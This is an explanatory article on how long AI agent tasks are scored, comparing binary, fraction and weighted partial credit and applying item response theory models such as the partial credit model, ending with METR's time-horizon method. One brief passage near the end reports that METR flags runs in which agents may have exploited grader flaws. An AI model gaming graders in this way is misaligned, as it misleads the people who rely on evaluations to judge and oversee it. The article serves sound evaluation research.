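# Partial credit in evaluations of long AI agent tasks

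## What a score for a long agent task records

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act through tools over many steps. It can open files, run programs, use websites or send messages, and check the results. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and these tasks have become long. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 desktop tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators, the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and one leading agent made an average of 318 tool calls per task. Agents often finish only part of such a task. Many benchmarks record only whether the agent finished the whole task, while others give partial credit, a score above zero for unfinished work. The choice of scoring method can change which of two agents ranks higher.

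### From a task to a table

A task is an instruction with a stated criterion of success. The agent works on it in an environment, usually a sealed computer system that starts from the same state every time. Each attempt is called a run. Afterwards a grader (a program, another language model or a person) examines the result and scores it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

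The scores of several agents on a set of tasks form a table with one row per agent and one column per task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, calls this a response matrix. An entry can be 0, 1, a number in between, or blank if nobody ran that agent on that task. Each row stands for a model and the software around it, because the same model can score differently depending on how that software searches, calls tools and recovers from errors. An agent's headline score on a benchmark is usually the average of its row.

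The same tasks can produce quite different tables of scores. The Stanford collection has four tables for MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions: raw competition scores, a continuous version, a pass-or-fail version, and whether the agent beat the median.

### One run under several rules

Suppose an agent has to prepare the March travel-expense report and send it to the finance director. The task's author lists ten checkpoints, which are intermediate results that a grader can mark as reached or not reached. The agent must find the receipts folder, copy out every receipt, get the dates right, get the amounts right, convert foreign currencies, assign project codes, flag a hotel bill above the limit, and ask an employee about a missing receipt. It must then correct the total when the employee replies, and send the report to the finance director. One run reaches the first eight checkpoints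 and stops.

Binary scoring gives 1 for a fully completed task and 0 for anything less. The run gets 0, as would a run in which the agent never found the folder. The fraction score is the share of checkpoints reached, here 0.8. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, a benchmark set in a simulated software firm, combined the two:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent reached every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

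The second half of the score is a completion bonus, which an agent gets only by finishing. The expense run earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0, or 0.4.

Checkpoints can have different weights. If the task author gives one point for each of the first eight and four points for each of the last two, because a report nobody receives is of little use, the run earns 8 of 16 points, or 0.5. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives a bug-fixing task weights of 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a working fix, 0.20 for leaving the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. These weights are the task author's judgements, and another author could defend different ones.

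A score can also give credit for a partly finished checkpoint. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, divides checkpoints into smaller steps and reports three partial scores alongside the rate of complete success. A checkpoint with nine of its ten steps right scores 0 under the strictest of the three and 0.9 under the next strictest.

A pass mark is a cut-off that turns a continuous score into pass or fail. It suits tasks whose result is a measurement, such as the speed of a program, and that have no natural finishing point. For such tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the cut-off at a level that represents human performance. Evaluators can also apply a pass mark to a fraction score. The expense run, which scored 0.8, passes with a mark of 0.75 and fails with one of 0.95. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues,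 2026) applied several marks to the same runs on 46 command-line tasks. The strongest model tested, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks at a mark of 0.95 and 19.6% at 1.0.

Suppose two agents each attempt the expense report and a second task that also has ten checkpoints with the same weights. Agent A reaches the first eight checkpoints of both tasks. Agent B finishes one task but reaches only the first two checkpoints of the other.

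| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0.50 | B |
| Fraction, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Half fraction, half completion bonus | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Fraction, last two checkpoints worth four points each | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |
| Pass mark of 0.75 on the equal-weight fraction | 1 | 0.50 | A |
| Pass mark of 0.95 on the equal-weight fraction | 0 | 0.50 | B |

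Real agents also change rank depending on whether partial credit counts. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four models 25 banking tasks, with all instructions at the start, and ran each model eight times on each task. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.513 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.438, but Opus fully passed more runs, 84 of 200 (42.0%) against Gemini's 77 (38.5%). Gemini had 28 runs with scores between 0 and 1, which must have averaged about 0.9 to produce its mean, while Opus had only four. The 95% intervals for the two averages are wide, 0.36 to 0.66 for Gemini and 0.28 to 0.60 for Opus, so these data do not settle which model is better under either rule.

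Across the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between pass rate and average score was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### What the score is for

The ranking to believe depends on how the scores will be used. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out a view, familiar from educational testing, that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used, not of the test itself. On that view, we can't judge whether 0.8 is the right score for the expense run until we decide what it should represent. It might be the value of the delivered work, the agent's ability, or the chance that a later agent will finish.

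The value of an unfinished expense report depends mostly on how much work it takes to finish. A score of 0 looks harsh when a colleague could correct the total and send the file in a few minutes. But a run that reaches nine of ten checkpoints and misses only the corrected total gets a fraction score of 0.9, even though the finance director now has a wrong figure without knowing it. Rupawalla reports a similar case in a task about merchant returns. All four models charged the customer twice for the same fees, in 27 of 32 runs, and in 23 of those runs the customer ended up $344.20 short. Equal credit per checkpoint is a poor fit when one error spoils the rest, and works better for tasks made of separately usable pieces, such as ten unrelated letters to translate.

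Even a full score can overstate the value of an agent's work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Research Update* (2025) that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of software issues. METR staff then reviewed some of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. The model is now old, but the gap between passing tests and delivering usable work depends on what the tests check.

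Someone who wants to measure ability has little interest in the expense report itself. In a forum comment, Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, distinguished two schools of thought about benchmarks. Sometimes the task itself matters, as when the question is whether any AI system can break into a certain kind of network. More often, Barry thinks, the tasks matter only as evidence of what a model can do. For that purpose, the run that reached nine checkpoints is better evidence of ability than the run that reached eight. Binary scoring discards this evidence. Khanal and colleagues point out that an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks gets 0, the same as an agent that completes one.

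A checkpoint helps measure ability only if stronger agents reach it more often than weaker ones. If every agent can find the receipts folder, the point for finding it raises all scores equally. Evaluators can use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, to work out how much each result should count.

Safety evaluators care most about the chance that a later agent will finish, because they want warning before an agent can complete a dangerous task. This chance is harder to infer from a score. For example, an agent with a fraction score of 0.8 on a task with ten checkpoints might fail the same two every time, in which case it has no chance of finishing until something about it changes. Or it might have an independent 80% chance of passing each checkpoint, in which case it already finishes about 11%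 of its runs (0.8 to the tenth power). With a 90% chance at each, it would finish about 35%.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested whether multiplying an agent's chances of passing successive checkpoints predicts how often it completes the whole task. On ten tasks, using the models of the time, they estimated the chance of passing each checkpoint given the ones before and compared the product with the share of full runs that succeeded. When success required passing every checkpoint in order, the estimate missed on one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents also solved tasks by routes that skipped the checkpoints. These comparisons used the same agent on the same task, so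 forecasting a later agent's success also requires an assumption about how its chance at each checkpoint will change.

### Averages over repeated runs

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next under identical conditions, because the model's output involves chance. Evaluators therefore run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *C* of *N* runs, *C*/*N* estimates its chance of success on that task. The agent's success rate on the benchmark is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

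With partial credit, an average score no longer measures how often an agent finishes the task. An agent that scores 0.5 in every run because it always gets halfway has the same average as one that scores 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. The first agent never finishes, but someone who can check the second agent's results and try again will soon get a completed task.

A success rate of 0.5 under binary scoring is also ambiguous. The agent may always solve half of the tasks and never the others, or it may solve each task half the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes this point about averages in general and compares three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which matters when a user can retry. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs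 succeed, which matters when nobody will check the results. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs on a task has a pass^3 of about 42%.

The two models from Bank-World rank in opposite order on pass@8, the share of tasks fully passed at least once in eight runs, and pass^8, the share fully passed in all eight. Gemini passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, so it scored 76% on pass@8 and 0% on pass^8. Opus passed 17 at least once and six every time, so it scored 68% and 24%.

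### Columns without differences

Under binary scoring, a task that every agent fails lowers their average scores without changing their ranking. A task that every agent passes doesn't change the ranking either. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half and zero when *p* is 0 or 1.

When only full completion counts, many models can score zero on a hard benchmark, as ten of the 17 models in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench do. Partial credit separates some of these ties. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both passed no task even with a pass mark of 0.95, but their average scores were 0.25 and 0.10, and Kimi had five runs that came close to passing. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Among the models that passed exactly one task at that mark, average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32, and with a single run per task, a difference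 of that size may well be luck.

A row of zeros cannot rank agents, but it does limit how high an agent's success rate is likely to be. Eight failures in eight runs rule out, at 95% confidence, a success chance above roughly 31%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out the corresponding limits for tasks with ordered checkpoints. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four checkpoints, starting each attempt from a prepared position. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing over as many as 169 further attempts at single checkpoints. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent will do no better at any checkpoint in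 real use than it could from the prepared positions, which the test cannot check.

Zeros can also come from a fault in the task. Anthropic's rule of thumb for engineers is that when a leading model fails every one of many runs, the task is most likely broken. One Bank-World task received zero in all 32 runs, but in the run that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read a loan balance and then left it out of its calculation. That run received no partial credit because the benchmark sets the whole score to zero when a run fails a mandatory requirement.

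Partial credit can't distinguish between agents that all finish a task, because a finished run scores 1 under every rule in the table above. Telling them apart requires harder tasks. Anthropic suggests keeping the easy tasks as a regression suite, where a drop below nearly 100% is a sign that something has broken.

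## Partial-credit models from item response theory

Item response theory uses the same table of agents' scores on tasks as an average does. The analyst assumes that each agent has an unobserved ability and each task an unobserved difficulty, and specifies how these determine the probability of each score. The analyst then estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. Researchers in educational testing built partial-credit models for exams in which some questions carry several marks, and had published the main ones by the early 1990s.

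### Models for pass or fail

In the simplest model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that an agent passes a task is

P(pass) = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the agent's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, on a common scale. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. An agent's chance of passing is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.72. The probability depends only on the difference between θ and δ, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average ability or the average difficulty.

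The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination, or slope, *a*:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − δ))

With a slope of 2, the chance of passing rises from 12% to 88% as ability increases from one unit below the task's difficulty to one unit above it. With a slope of 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. A task that depends on a website that often times out would have a low slope, because strong agents fail it nearly as often as weak ones.

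### From pass or fail to points

Masters extended the Rasch model to tasks worth several points in 1982, in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*. The partial credit model (PCM) works by comparing neighbouring scores. Take all the runs that earned either *k* − 1 or *k* points on a task and ignore the rest. Among these runs, the PCM assumes that the chance of the higher score follows a Rasch model with its own difficulty δₖ:

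P(X = k, given that X is k − 1 or k) = σ(θ − δₖ)

The odds of scoring *k* rather than *k* − 1 are therefore exp(θ − δₖ). Multiplying the odds of 1 against 0, of 2 against 1, and so on up to *k* gives the odds of *k* against 0, which are exp[(θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δₖ)]. The probabilities of all the scores must add up to 1, so each of these terms has to be divided by their total:

P(X = k) = exp[(θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δₖ)] ÷ (the sum of such terms for every score from 0 to the maximum)

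The term for a score of 0 is 1. For a task worth one point, the model reduces to the Rasch model. Tasks can differ in how many points they are worth and in how hard each score step is, so the model suits a benchmark where one task has three checkpoints and another has twelve.

Each step difficulty δₖ is the ability at which scores of *k* − 1 and *k* are equally likely. The average of a task's step difficulties can serve as the task's overall difficulty. *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model* (Linacre) describes this overall difficulty as the ability at which the lowest and highest scores are equally likely.

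The generalized partial credit model (GPCM) adds a slope to each task, so that every θ − δⱼ in the formula becomes a(θ − δⱼ). A lower slope flattens the curves around their crossing points without moving those points. Muraki introduced the model in *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992) and tried it on 3,679 American eighth-graders' answers to 16 questions from a national mathematics assessment. Letting the slopes vary cut the measure of misfit (minus twice the log likelihood) from 69,688 to 68,748. If the slopes had been equal, the 16 extra parameters would have cut it by about 16.

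### A task worth three points

Suppose an agent has to write a briefing with a chart, a table and a list of sources, and earns one point for each correct part. Let the step difficulties be δ = (−1, 0, 2). Each difficulty applies to a one-point increase in the score, not to a particular part of the briefing, so δ₁ describes the move from no points to one, whichever part earned the point. The calculation for an agent with θ = 0 is as follows.

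| Score | Sum of (θ − δⱼ) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The agent earns full marks in 5% of its runs, and its expected score is 1.36 points, or 45% of the maximum. An agent with θ = 1 earns full marks in 21% of its runs, and its expected score is 1.94 points, or 65%. The difference in ability is the same under either scoring rule, but the better agent's score is about four times as high under binary scoring and less than 1.5 times as high under fraction scoring.

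### Thresholds and sequences

Two other models use almost the same ingredients. In the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, a pass-or-fail curve applies to every possible cut-off at once:

P(X ≥ k) = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

We can picture each run's performance as the agent's ability plus some luck, and its score as the number of thresholds that performance exceeds. The thresholds must rise with the score, because a run can't reach a score of three without also passing the threshold for two.

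The sequential model, which Gerhard Tutz proposed in 1990, gives the chance of passing a score step to those who have reached it:

P(X ≥ k, given that X ≥ k − 1) = σ(θ − δₖ)

In the sequential model, the chance of full marks is the product of the chances at each step. Højmark and colleagues tested the same multiplication on agents, but they estimated the chance for each checkpoint separately, while the sequential model derives the chances from one ability and a list of difficulties. Later steps can be easier than earlier ones. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, gives the example of working out (√49 − 9)³, where subtracting 9 from 7 is easier than finding the square root but can only be done after it.

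The same three numbers mean different things in the three models. With −1, 0 and 2 as the parameters, slopes of 1 and θ = 0, the scores are distributed like this:

| Model | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.36 |
| Graded response | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.35 |
| Sequential | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.14 |

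A final parameter of 2 gives a probability of 12% in each model, but that probability applies to a different set of runs in each. In the graded response model, 12% of all runs earn full marks. In the sequential model, 12% of the runs that reach two points go on to earn the third. In the PCM, 12% of the runs that end with two or three points end with three.

Early readers of the PCM took it for a sequential model. Tutz (2019), in *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models*, quotes Masters's 1982 paper describing the third difficulty as governing whether someone who has reached level two completes the third step. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show why this reading fails, using two versions of an arithmetic problem. In both, pupils add two numbers and divide the result. The final step is a square root in one version and, in the other,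 an integral that almost no one their age can solve. Among pupils of a given ability, 10% score 0, 45% score 1 and 45% get the division right in either version. When the final step is the square root, two thirds of those who get the division right also complete it, so 15% of all pupils score 2. When it is the integral, nearly all of the 45% stay at 2.

The division is equally hard in both versions, and half of those who reach it succeed. But the PCM estimates δ₂ by comparing the number of scores of 2 with the number of scores of 1, which is 15 to 45 in the first version and 45 to 45 in the second. The estimate is therefore 1.1 units higher in the first version, where the last step is easier. Likewise, replacing the final checkpoint of an agent task with a harder one would change the fitted difficulty of the score step before it, even though the earlier checkpoints stayed the same.

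The choice of model should depend on how agents earn points. The PCM and GPCM suit tasks whose checkpoints an agent can reach in many orders, so that the score is a count of the checkpoints reached. The multi-step tasks in the benchmark *OmniStepBench* (2026) are roughly of this kind. They give credit for independently verifiable intermediate states, although the benchmark weights these states by importance. The sequential model suits tasks with a single path, such as the hacking challenges in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), where each checkpoint follows from the last. It is a poor choice if agents can bypass a checkpoint, as they often did in the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

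The graded response model suits judgements of overall quality, where a grader rates a finished report from poor to excellent and nobody records the stages of its production. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, chose it for ratings by language models, partly because the PCM assumes the same slope for every item. The graded response model also suits measurements, such as a program's speed, that an evaluator has divided into bands.

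If the graded response model holds for the full range of scores, pass-or-fail results at any pass mark follow an ordinary two-parameter curve with the same abilities. Tutz points out that the other two models don't keep their form when scores are merged this way, because each of their difficulties is defined only for runs in certain categories. Under the PCM in the briefing example, the log odds of full marks rise by 2.0 between θ = −1 and θ = 0 but by only 1.1 between θ = 2 and θ = 3, whereas on a logistic curve the two rises would be equal. So if the PCM describes the points, a logistic curve fitted to complete successes, of the kind METR uses for its time horizons, can only be an approximation.

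### How much a partial score tells

Fisher information measures how much a result reveals about θ. Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a Rasch item, the information is *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a pass-or-fail result. Verhelst and Verstralen note that the information in the PCM also equals the variance of the score. In the GPCM, it is the variance times *a*².

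At θ = 0 the briefing task has a score variance of 0.63. The information left under binary scoring is the square of the rate at which *p*, the chance of full marks, rises with ability, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). That rate is *p* times the gap between the maximum and expected scores, here 0.054 × (3 − 1.36) = 0.089, so the information is 0.15.

| Ability θ | Chance of full marks | Expected share of points | Information, all points | Information, full completion only | Ratio |
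|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8% | 25% | 0.54 | 0.04 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 5% | 45% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 21% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 47% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 72% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

Partial credit therefore helps most where full success is rare. With 20 tasks like this one and an agent at θ = 0, the standard error is about 0.28 with partial credit and 0.57 with binary scoring. Binary scoring would need about 80 tasks to reach the same precision. For an agent that finishes most of its runs, partial credit adds almost no information, because nearly every run scores two or three points and binary scoring already distinguishes those two scores.

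The gain depends on the model being right, especially its assumption that a single ability underlies all three points. An agent might be good at charts and tables but hopeless at tracing sources. Its first two points would then give a precise estimate of a different ability from the one it needs to finish the briefing. This is a bigger concern for forecasting completion than for ranking agents.

Muraki (1993), in *Information Functions of the Generalized Partial Credit Model IRT NAEP*, extended the concept of information from binary items to the GPCM and used it to study the effect of merging score categories. Merging can't add information, and binary scoring merges the most, leaving only two categories.

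### When adding up the points is enough

Under the PCM, the probability of an agent's full set of scores is a product with one factor per task. The only part of this product that depends on both θ and the scores is exp(θ × total points). The total is therefore a sufficient statistic: if the task difficulties are known, it contains all the information in the scores about the agent's ability. Two agents that attempted the same tasks and earned the same total get the same ability estimate, regardless of which tasks their points came from. The total is not a sufficient statistic in the graded response and sequential models.

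The PCM would therefore rank agent A above agent B in the earlier example with two ten-checkpoint tasks, whatever the step difficulties, because A has 16 points (8 + 8) and B has 12 (10 + 2). In the GPCM, the sufficient statistic is the sum of the task scores, each multiplied by its task's slope, so B ranks above A only if the slope of the task it finished is more than three times that of the other.

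The plain total is enough only if all the agents attempted the same tasks and the tasks share a slope. If some agents skipped the hard tasks, their totals aren't comparable with the others and have to be corrected using the estimated difficulties. The total also ranks agents without showing how far apart they are in ability. In the table above, equal steps in ability raise the expected share of points from 25% to 45%, 65%, 80% and then 90%, so an agent near the top of a benchmark can improve a lot while its score rises only a little.

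Two test-takers attempt the same three questions, one easy and two hard. One solves only the two hard questions, and the other solves the easy question and one hard question. The Rasch model gives them equal ability, because the first test-taker's surprising failure on the easy question offsets the surprising success on the hard ones. Many people expect success on hard items to count for more, and Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024) argue in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* that correct answers to two hard questions imply higher proficiency than correct answers to one easy and one hard question. That is true if the two test-takers faced different questions.

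### Weight and difficulty

A task marked out of five counts five times as much toward the total as a task marked out of one. *Partial Credit Models*, a chapter from an online course on educational measurement, argues that the maximum should depend on how well the task separates strong from weak test-takers. Test writers often justify a high maximum by saying that the task is hard or takes a long time, but the chapter rejects both reasons. A hard task may separate test-takers badly, for instance if most successes are lucky guesses.

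The chapter illustrates this with about 5,000 students' answers to seven questions from the 2018 PISA survey about how well informed they were on topics such as climate change and hunger. Each question had four options, coded 0 to 3, and the seven were of similar difficulty. When the model estimated the top answer's score from the data, the result was 7.7 for hunger and 4.0 for climate change. But the test's reliability rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, so equal weights had done little harm.

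In an agent benchmark, the weight of a task under the PCM depends on how many checkpoints its author divides it into. Suppose a task has five checkpoints, and a second version splits each of them into two that always pass or fail together. The second version provides no new information, but the PCM gives it twice the weight. The GPCM can correct for this by estimating a slope half as large for the second version.

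The usual average of fraction scores, in which every task counts equally whatever its number of checkpoints, is a special case that weights each point by 1 divided by the task's maximum score. Those weights are right for measuring ability if a task's slope is inversely proportional to its number of checkpoints. That seems a more reasonable default for agent tasks than equal slopes, since the number of checkpoints is largely a matter of taste. Weights based on practical importance, such as those in *OmniStepBench*, serve a different purpose. Sending the expense report may deserve its four points even if almost every agent that gets that far sends it.

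### Step difficulties out of order

The PCM does not require step difficulties to increase from one step to the next. If a task worth two points has δ = (1, −1), then at θ = 0, 42% of runs score 0, 16% score 1 and 42% score 2. A score of 1 is not the most likely result at any ability. On one question in the assessment that Muraki analysed, 64% of students were in the lowest category, 1% in the middle and 35% in the highest.

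Psychometricians call such difficulties disordered. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)*, a note for users of Rasch models, explains that disordering makes a category less likely to be observed, not easier to perform. The second point is no easier to get than the first, because every run with two points has also earned one. An agent task would show this pattern if the hard part came early, such as getting access to a locked account, and the rest was routine. Runs would then either fail to get access or finish the task, with few stopping in between.

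Researchers have long disputed whether disordering is a defect. Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, report that some researchers take it as evidence against the intended order of the categories. David Andrich, who developed a closely related model, defended that position in 2013 with a thought experiment. Two judges mark each essay independently, one deciding whether it deserves a Pass and the other whether it deserves a Distinction. If every essay that received a Distinction without a Pass is discarded, the remaining scores of 0, 1 and 2 follow the PCM exactly. A Distinction is supposed to be harder to earn than a Pass, so on this view the difficulties should rise, and if they don't, there is a problem with the categories.

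Tutz accepts the derivation but not the conclusion. Discarding the contradictory verdicts puts the scores in order, and the algebra works whatever the two difficulties are. This seems right about the model, but disordered estimates are still worth looking into for an evaluator, because they indicate a score that agents seldom get and may be based on very few runs. In Muraki's data, one question had six categories, and none of the 3,679 students scored in the fifth. A benchmark with 17 agents and ten checkpoints per task will have many more empty categories.

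### Checkpoints of one task are not separate items

All the calculations for a whole table of scores multiply probabilities across items. This requires local independence, meaning that once ability is known, the result on one item gives no information about the result on another. Fang and colleagues include this assumption in their formula for a complete set of answers. The assumption is plausible for two unrelated agent tasks that each start from a fresh environment.

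Item results within a single run are usually not independent, even for agents of identical ability. An agent that opens the wrong receipts folder at the start of the expense report will also get the dates, amounts and currencies wrong. These failures come from one mistake, so an agent that fails one of these items is far more likely to fail the others. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task with a ten-item checklist on which one run satisfied nine items and failed the last, the check of the final result. Entering those ten marks as ten separate items would ignore any such dependence between them.

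In the extreme case, ten checkpoints always pass or fail together, each with a one-half chance of passing and a slope of 1. If a model treats them as independent items, the run's information is calculated as ten times 0.25, or 2.5 units, which gives a standard error of 0.63. But the run contains only one independent result, so the correct information is 0.25 units and the correct standard error is 2.0.

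Weaker dependence also makes the model's standard errors too small. If a task's ten checkpoints have a correlation of 0.3 with one another among equally able agents, their total varies 3.7 times as much as it would if they were independent, and the standard error should be about 1.9 times as large as the model's estimate. A benchmark of 50 such tasks has 500 checkpoints but roughly the precision of 135 independent ones. Some differences between agents would therefore appear statistically significant when they were not.

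Dependence between items can also raise the true precision. Verhelst and Verstralen computed the information from two equally hard items when passing both was as likely as independence implies, more likely, or less likely. No case gave the most information at every ability, but the highest peak occurred when passing both was more likely. A standard error computed from the wrong model can therefore be too large or too small. The overstated precision described above arises when one accident, such as a misread instruction or a lucky search, affects ten checkpoints and the model counts it ten times.

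### One graded item per task

The simplest remedy is to add up the checkpoints of each task and treat the total as one item with several score categories. Psychometricians call a group of related items a testlet. Verhelst and Verstralen proved that for a wide class of dependence among binary items, the testlet's total follows the PCM exactly. Describing every possible interaction among ten checkpoints could need as many as 1,023 parameters, but the PCM combines their effects into ten step difficulties. If the checkpoints turn out to be independent, the total still carries the same information about ability as the separate marks.

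The proof does not establish that every task should have the same slope, and Verhelst and Verstralen warn that the PCM may still be wrong for this reason. In the example of ten checkpoints that always pass or fail together, the task's score is always 0 or 10. The PCM implies that the odds of 10 against 0 grow by a factor of e¹⁰ for each unit of ability, but the true factor is e. The GPCM can fit a slope of 0.1, which brings the information back to the correct 0.25. For agent tasks with closely linked checkpoints, a graded item with its own slope is therefore safer than one with a shared slope.

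The same mathematics can be used to check whether checkpoints are independent. If a task's two checkpoints are independent Rasch items, the second step difficulty must exceed the first by at least the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With three checkpoints, each gap must be at least the logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The briefing task has gaps of 1 and 2, so its step difficulties could not have come from three independent checkpoints. Disordered difficulties always fail the check. On a task scored by counting checkpoints, they are a sign that the checkpoints tend to succeed or fail together. Estimates from a small sample can break the rule by chance, so Verhelst and Verstralen supply a significance test. They also suggest the more direct method of counting how many test-takers passed both items of a pair and comparing that with the number the Rasch model predicts.

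### A shared task effect

A single graded item hides which checkpoints an agent reached. An evaluator who wants to find a faulty checkpoint, or to know which part of a task is hardest, needs a model that keeps the separate marks. A testlet model does this by adding a term that all the checkpoints of a task share. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used one for language models that graded several pupils' answers to the same question. Applied to agents, their formula reads:

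P(agent i passes checkpoint j of task t) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢₜ)

Here bⱼ is the difficulty of the checkpoint, and uᵢₜ is how much better or worse agent *i* does on task *t* than its general ability predicts. An agent that opened the wrong folder would get a negative *u* for the expense report, so its string of failures there would lower its estimated ability much less than it would without this term. The values of *u* have to be constrained, since otherwise they could explain every result and leave nothing for ability to explain. Cong and colleagues penalise large values of *u* five times as heavily as large values of ability or difficulty.

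If each agent has only one run per task, *u* combines the agent's lasting strength or weakness on that kind of work with the luck of that run. With repeated runs, an analyst can give these two effects separate terms. Repeated runs are not independent items either, since an agent with an unusual gap in its knowledge will fail the same task every time.

When an agent on a single-path task passes the first four of ten checkpoints and fails the fifth, it never attempts the last five. A testlet model with ten marks still records six failures. The sequential model records one failure and treats the last five checkpoints as missing.

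## METR's time horizon: continuous scores turned into pass or fail

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR. The *New York Times* has compared the resulting chart of AI progress to Moore's law, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

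Some of METR's tasks produce a graded score, but METR converts every score to pass or fail before fitting the curve. This doesn't affect the shortest tasks, which have only right and wrong answers, but it matters for tasks that take people a day. The horizons of the best agents now depend heavily on those longer tasks.

### From human times to a curve

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The other seven make up RE-Bench and are open-ended machine-learning research tasks, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, five of them from RE-Bench.

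METR measures the length of an HCAST task by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, with bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours, and a fourth person who gives up after ten hours doesn't change it. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate. METR (2026) had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks in the current suite that take eight hours or more.

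Each agent made about eight runs per task in the original study. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the current number as six. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the grader, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

A scoring program gives every run a score between 0 and 1. On HCAST tasks that allow scores in between, a run passes if it reaches the target score that the human participants had to reach. On RE-Bench, it must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. RE-Bench scores are based on measurements such as a program's running time, a language model's error on unseen text, or the share of 175 programming problems solved. An agent fails if it makes a program much faster but not as fast as the average participant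 did.

The RE-Bench pass mark fits the eight-hour rating well. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, a person with eight hours passes about half the time, so an agent that does equally well passes half of a set of eight-hour tasks. But the human participants could use AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of the 2025 paper, warns that this may have raised their scores. The pass marks would then be too high.

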